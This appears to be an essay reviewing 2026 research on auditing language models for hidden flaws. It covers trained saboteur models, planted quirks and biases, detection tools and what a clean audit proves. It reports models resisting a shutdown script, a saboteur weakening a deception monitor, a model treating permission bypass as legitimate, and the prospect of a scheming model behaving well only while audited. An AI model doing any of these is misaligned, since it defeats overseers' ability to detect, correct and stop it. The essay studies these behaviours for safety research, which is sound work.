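An audit can fail even after its tools have found the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one of them wrote a fix that made it stop looking for deception. An auditor had two hours to tell the three saboteurs from two harmless versions.

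An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model, with scores, summaries and an overall report. Using these, the human auditor classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about each of the three saboteurs. The agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of them.

For the other two, the agent's summaries of single conversations almost always noted the sabotage, but its overall report omitted it, apparently because so many other conversations showed milder misbehaviour. The human found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An AI tool that answers questions from millions of feature labels has to condense far more than this agent did, so people should be able to see the most worrying entries as well as the tool's conclusion.

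The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, but the harmless versions behaved worse than Claude models normally do, which made the agent's job harder. Treutlein and colleagues expect models that sabotage only through plausible mistakes to be much harder to catch.

### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

These success rates are informative about real audits only if planted flaws resemble natural ones. Planted flaws may be easier to find because researchers usually create them with a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave an obvious mark on the model's activations. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might leave a more diffuse mark.

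*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using several methods to train the same three harmless quirks into small models. The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

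How often tools found a quirk depended heavily on how the model had learned it. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's conversations. The rate was about 11% when the quirk was introduced during one of the model's original training stages, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

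The tools also did best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk. An auditor looking for a natural flaw in a frontier model often has no such version. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. Still, the large differences between training methods are a good reason not to rely on a single planted flaw.

Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers may train a model to resist auditors' questions, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and natural flaws may not come with such training. Planting a flaw can also damage the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes models with a hidden rule about whether to buy a car. Their training rewarded a single "yes" or "no", and afterwards they gave no reasons when an auditor asked. When the researchers retrained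 such models by a gentler method, the models' general abilities recovered. A simple internal tool's results also improved most on the models whose abilities recovered most.

But models that keep more of their abilities are not always easier to audit. Wang and colleagues also planted biases in 163 medical models, such as a tendency to choose lower doses for Asian patients. Among models biased on race, internal tools revealed more about those that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but among models biased on gender, they revealed less about those that had kept more of their ability to chat. All three tools helped the auditing agent with race, but honesty steering made results worse for age. How often a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias predicted success without internal tools.

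### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by using behaviour that arose naturally. AI agents looked for odd behaviour in models' replies to real users, then changed the prompts to find the cause. For instance, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short function that generates random numbers. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min", although "max" was not really a maximum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts.

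The researchers then asked a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change the behaviour. The agent saw the original conversation and could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions. Switching to other AI models did not help, and neither did having an agent spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

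The tools changed the agent's answers, sometimes for the better. With the random-number function, the natural language autoencoder gave the right clue by showing that the model was representing a number between a minimum and a maximum. But such successes were offset by cases in which a tool missed the cause or pointed to the wrong one. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the link between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the link for only 0.6% of the prompt changes that affected behaviour.

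This is strong evidence about diagnosing a known behaviour. An agent that can vary the prompt can find out what matters by experiment, for $1 to $2 per investigation, without relying on anyone's reading of the activations. The evidence is weaker for the audits in which companies use such tools. In a blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of their cases were simple mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be easier to read from activations.

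They also give the example of Anthropic reporting, after an audit, that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it considered that illegitimate. That is a causal claim, and the researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

Sometimes auditors can answer a question without any explanation. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give a model a little extra training on examples of a suspected behaviour, changing only a small share of the usual parameters. This reveals whether the model already had the behaviour, presumably because such a model needs little training to show it. The method exposed planted behaviours that standard tests missed, as well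 as natural ones in models with 27 to 35 billion parameters. Auditors have to know which behaviour they suspect, but not what triggers it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### What a clean audit is worth

When an audit finds nothing, its value depends on how often it would have found something. If the audit never raises a false alarm:

odds of a flaw after a clean audit = odds before × share of flaws the audit misses

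Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The table shows how a clean result should change that estimate if the success rates from the experiments applied to the real case.

| Audit | Share of flaws found | Probability of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pooled agents | 42% | 6.1% |
| Best tool in *AuditBench* | 58% | 4.5% |
| An audit that cuts the odds tenfold | 90% | 1.1% |
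| An audit that cuts them a hundredfold | 99% | 0.1% |

The first two audits are well worth running because they find about half of the flaws they look for, but they are weak evidence that a model is safe. Greenblatt expected interpretability to do no better than the third row. The real figures could also be worse than those in the table, since a scheming model might recognise the audit and behave well during it.

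### Three views of what would be enough

Nanda now aims for good odds of finding problems and does not expect to rule them out. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that finding deceptive AI with even medium reliability would be incredibly helpful, but that no field of safety should be expected to provide certainty. Nanda used to think interpretability had a low chance of mattering enormously, and now thinks it has a high chance of mattering moderately, as one safeguard among several.

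Nanda's team will also skip interpretability when something simpler works. Some models had interfered with a script that was going to shut them down before they finished a set of maths problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. A colleague read the models' written reasoning and found that they had interpreted their instructions as requiring them to finish the problems. When the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the models stopped resisting. The diagnosis didn't require examining the models' internals, and anyone can check it by repeating the experiment.

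In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei proposes a more ambitious goal, a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking. Developers would repeat the scan after each attempt to treat those problems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI would arrive first.

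A scan of this kind would not need a complete explanation of the network, but it would need a high detection rate on natural flaws, which none of these experiments has shown. The 2027 goal looks difficult to reach, because success rates on planted flaws were only about half and internal tools gave no benefit in the study of natural behaviour.

The Alignment Research Center questions whether people need to read explanations at all, and thinks an algorithm can use them directly. For example, in its work on the tiny models that pick the largest number, it used the explanation to estimate the model's accuracy. In principle, an algorithm could also take an explanation of why a model behaves well on trusted inputs and raise an alarm when the model produces a similar output for a different reason.

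This approach would remove much of the difficulty with long explanations, because they would not need labels, an index or concepts that people understand. But someone would have to define an explanation precisely enough for a program to use it, and people would still have to decide what the program should calculate. Certifying that a model is safe would also require the approach to work on models far larger than the ones that pick the largest number.

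The table sets out what each task seems to require.

| Task | What people have to read | Coverage needed | Trust needed in the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | a short lead, such as a suspicious feature or a prompt to try | low, though higher coverage should expose more flaws | little, because people can confirm the flaw by running the model |
| Diagnose a known behaviour | an account of one mechanism, or the results of a few experiments | high for that behaviour, low elsewhere | moderate, because changes to the prompt or activations can test the claimed cause |
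| Monitor a model in use | only the alarms | enough to detect the chosen warning signs on real inputs | high, although developers can measure false alarms |
| Certify that a flaw is absent | possibly very little, if a reliable checker exists; otherwise most of the explanation | nearly complete, including how the parts combine | very high, because no single experiment can confirm the claim |
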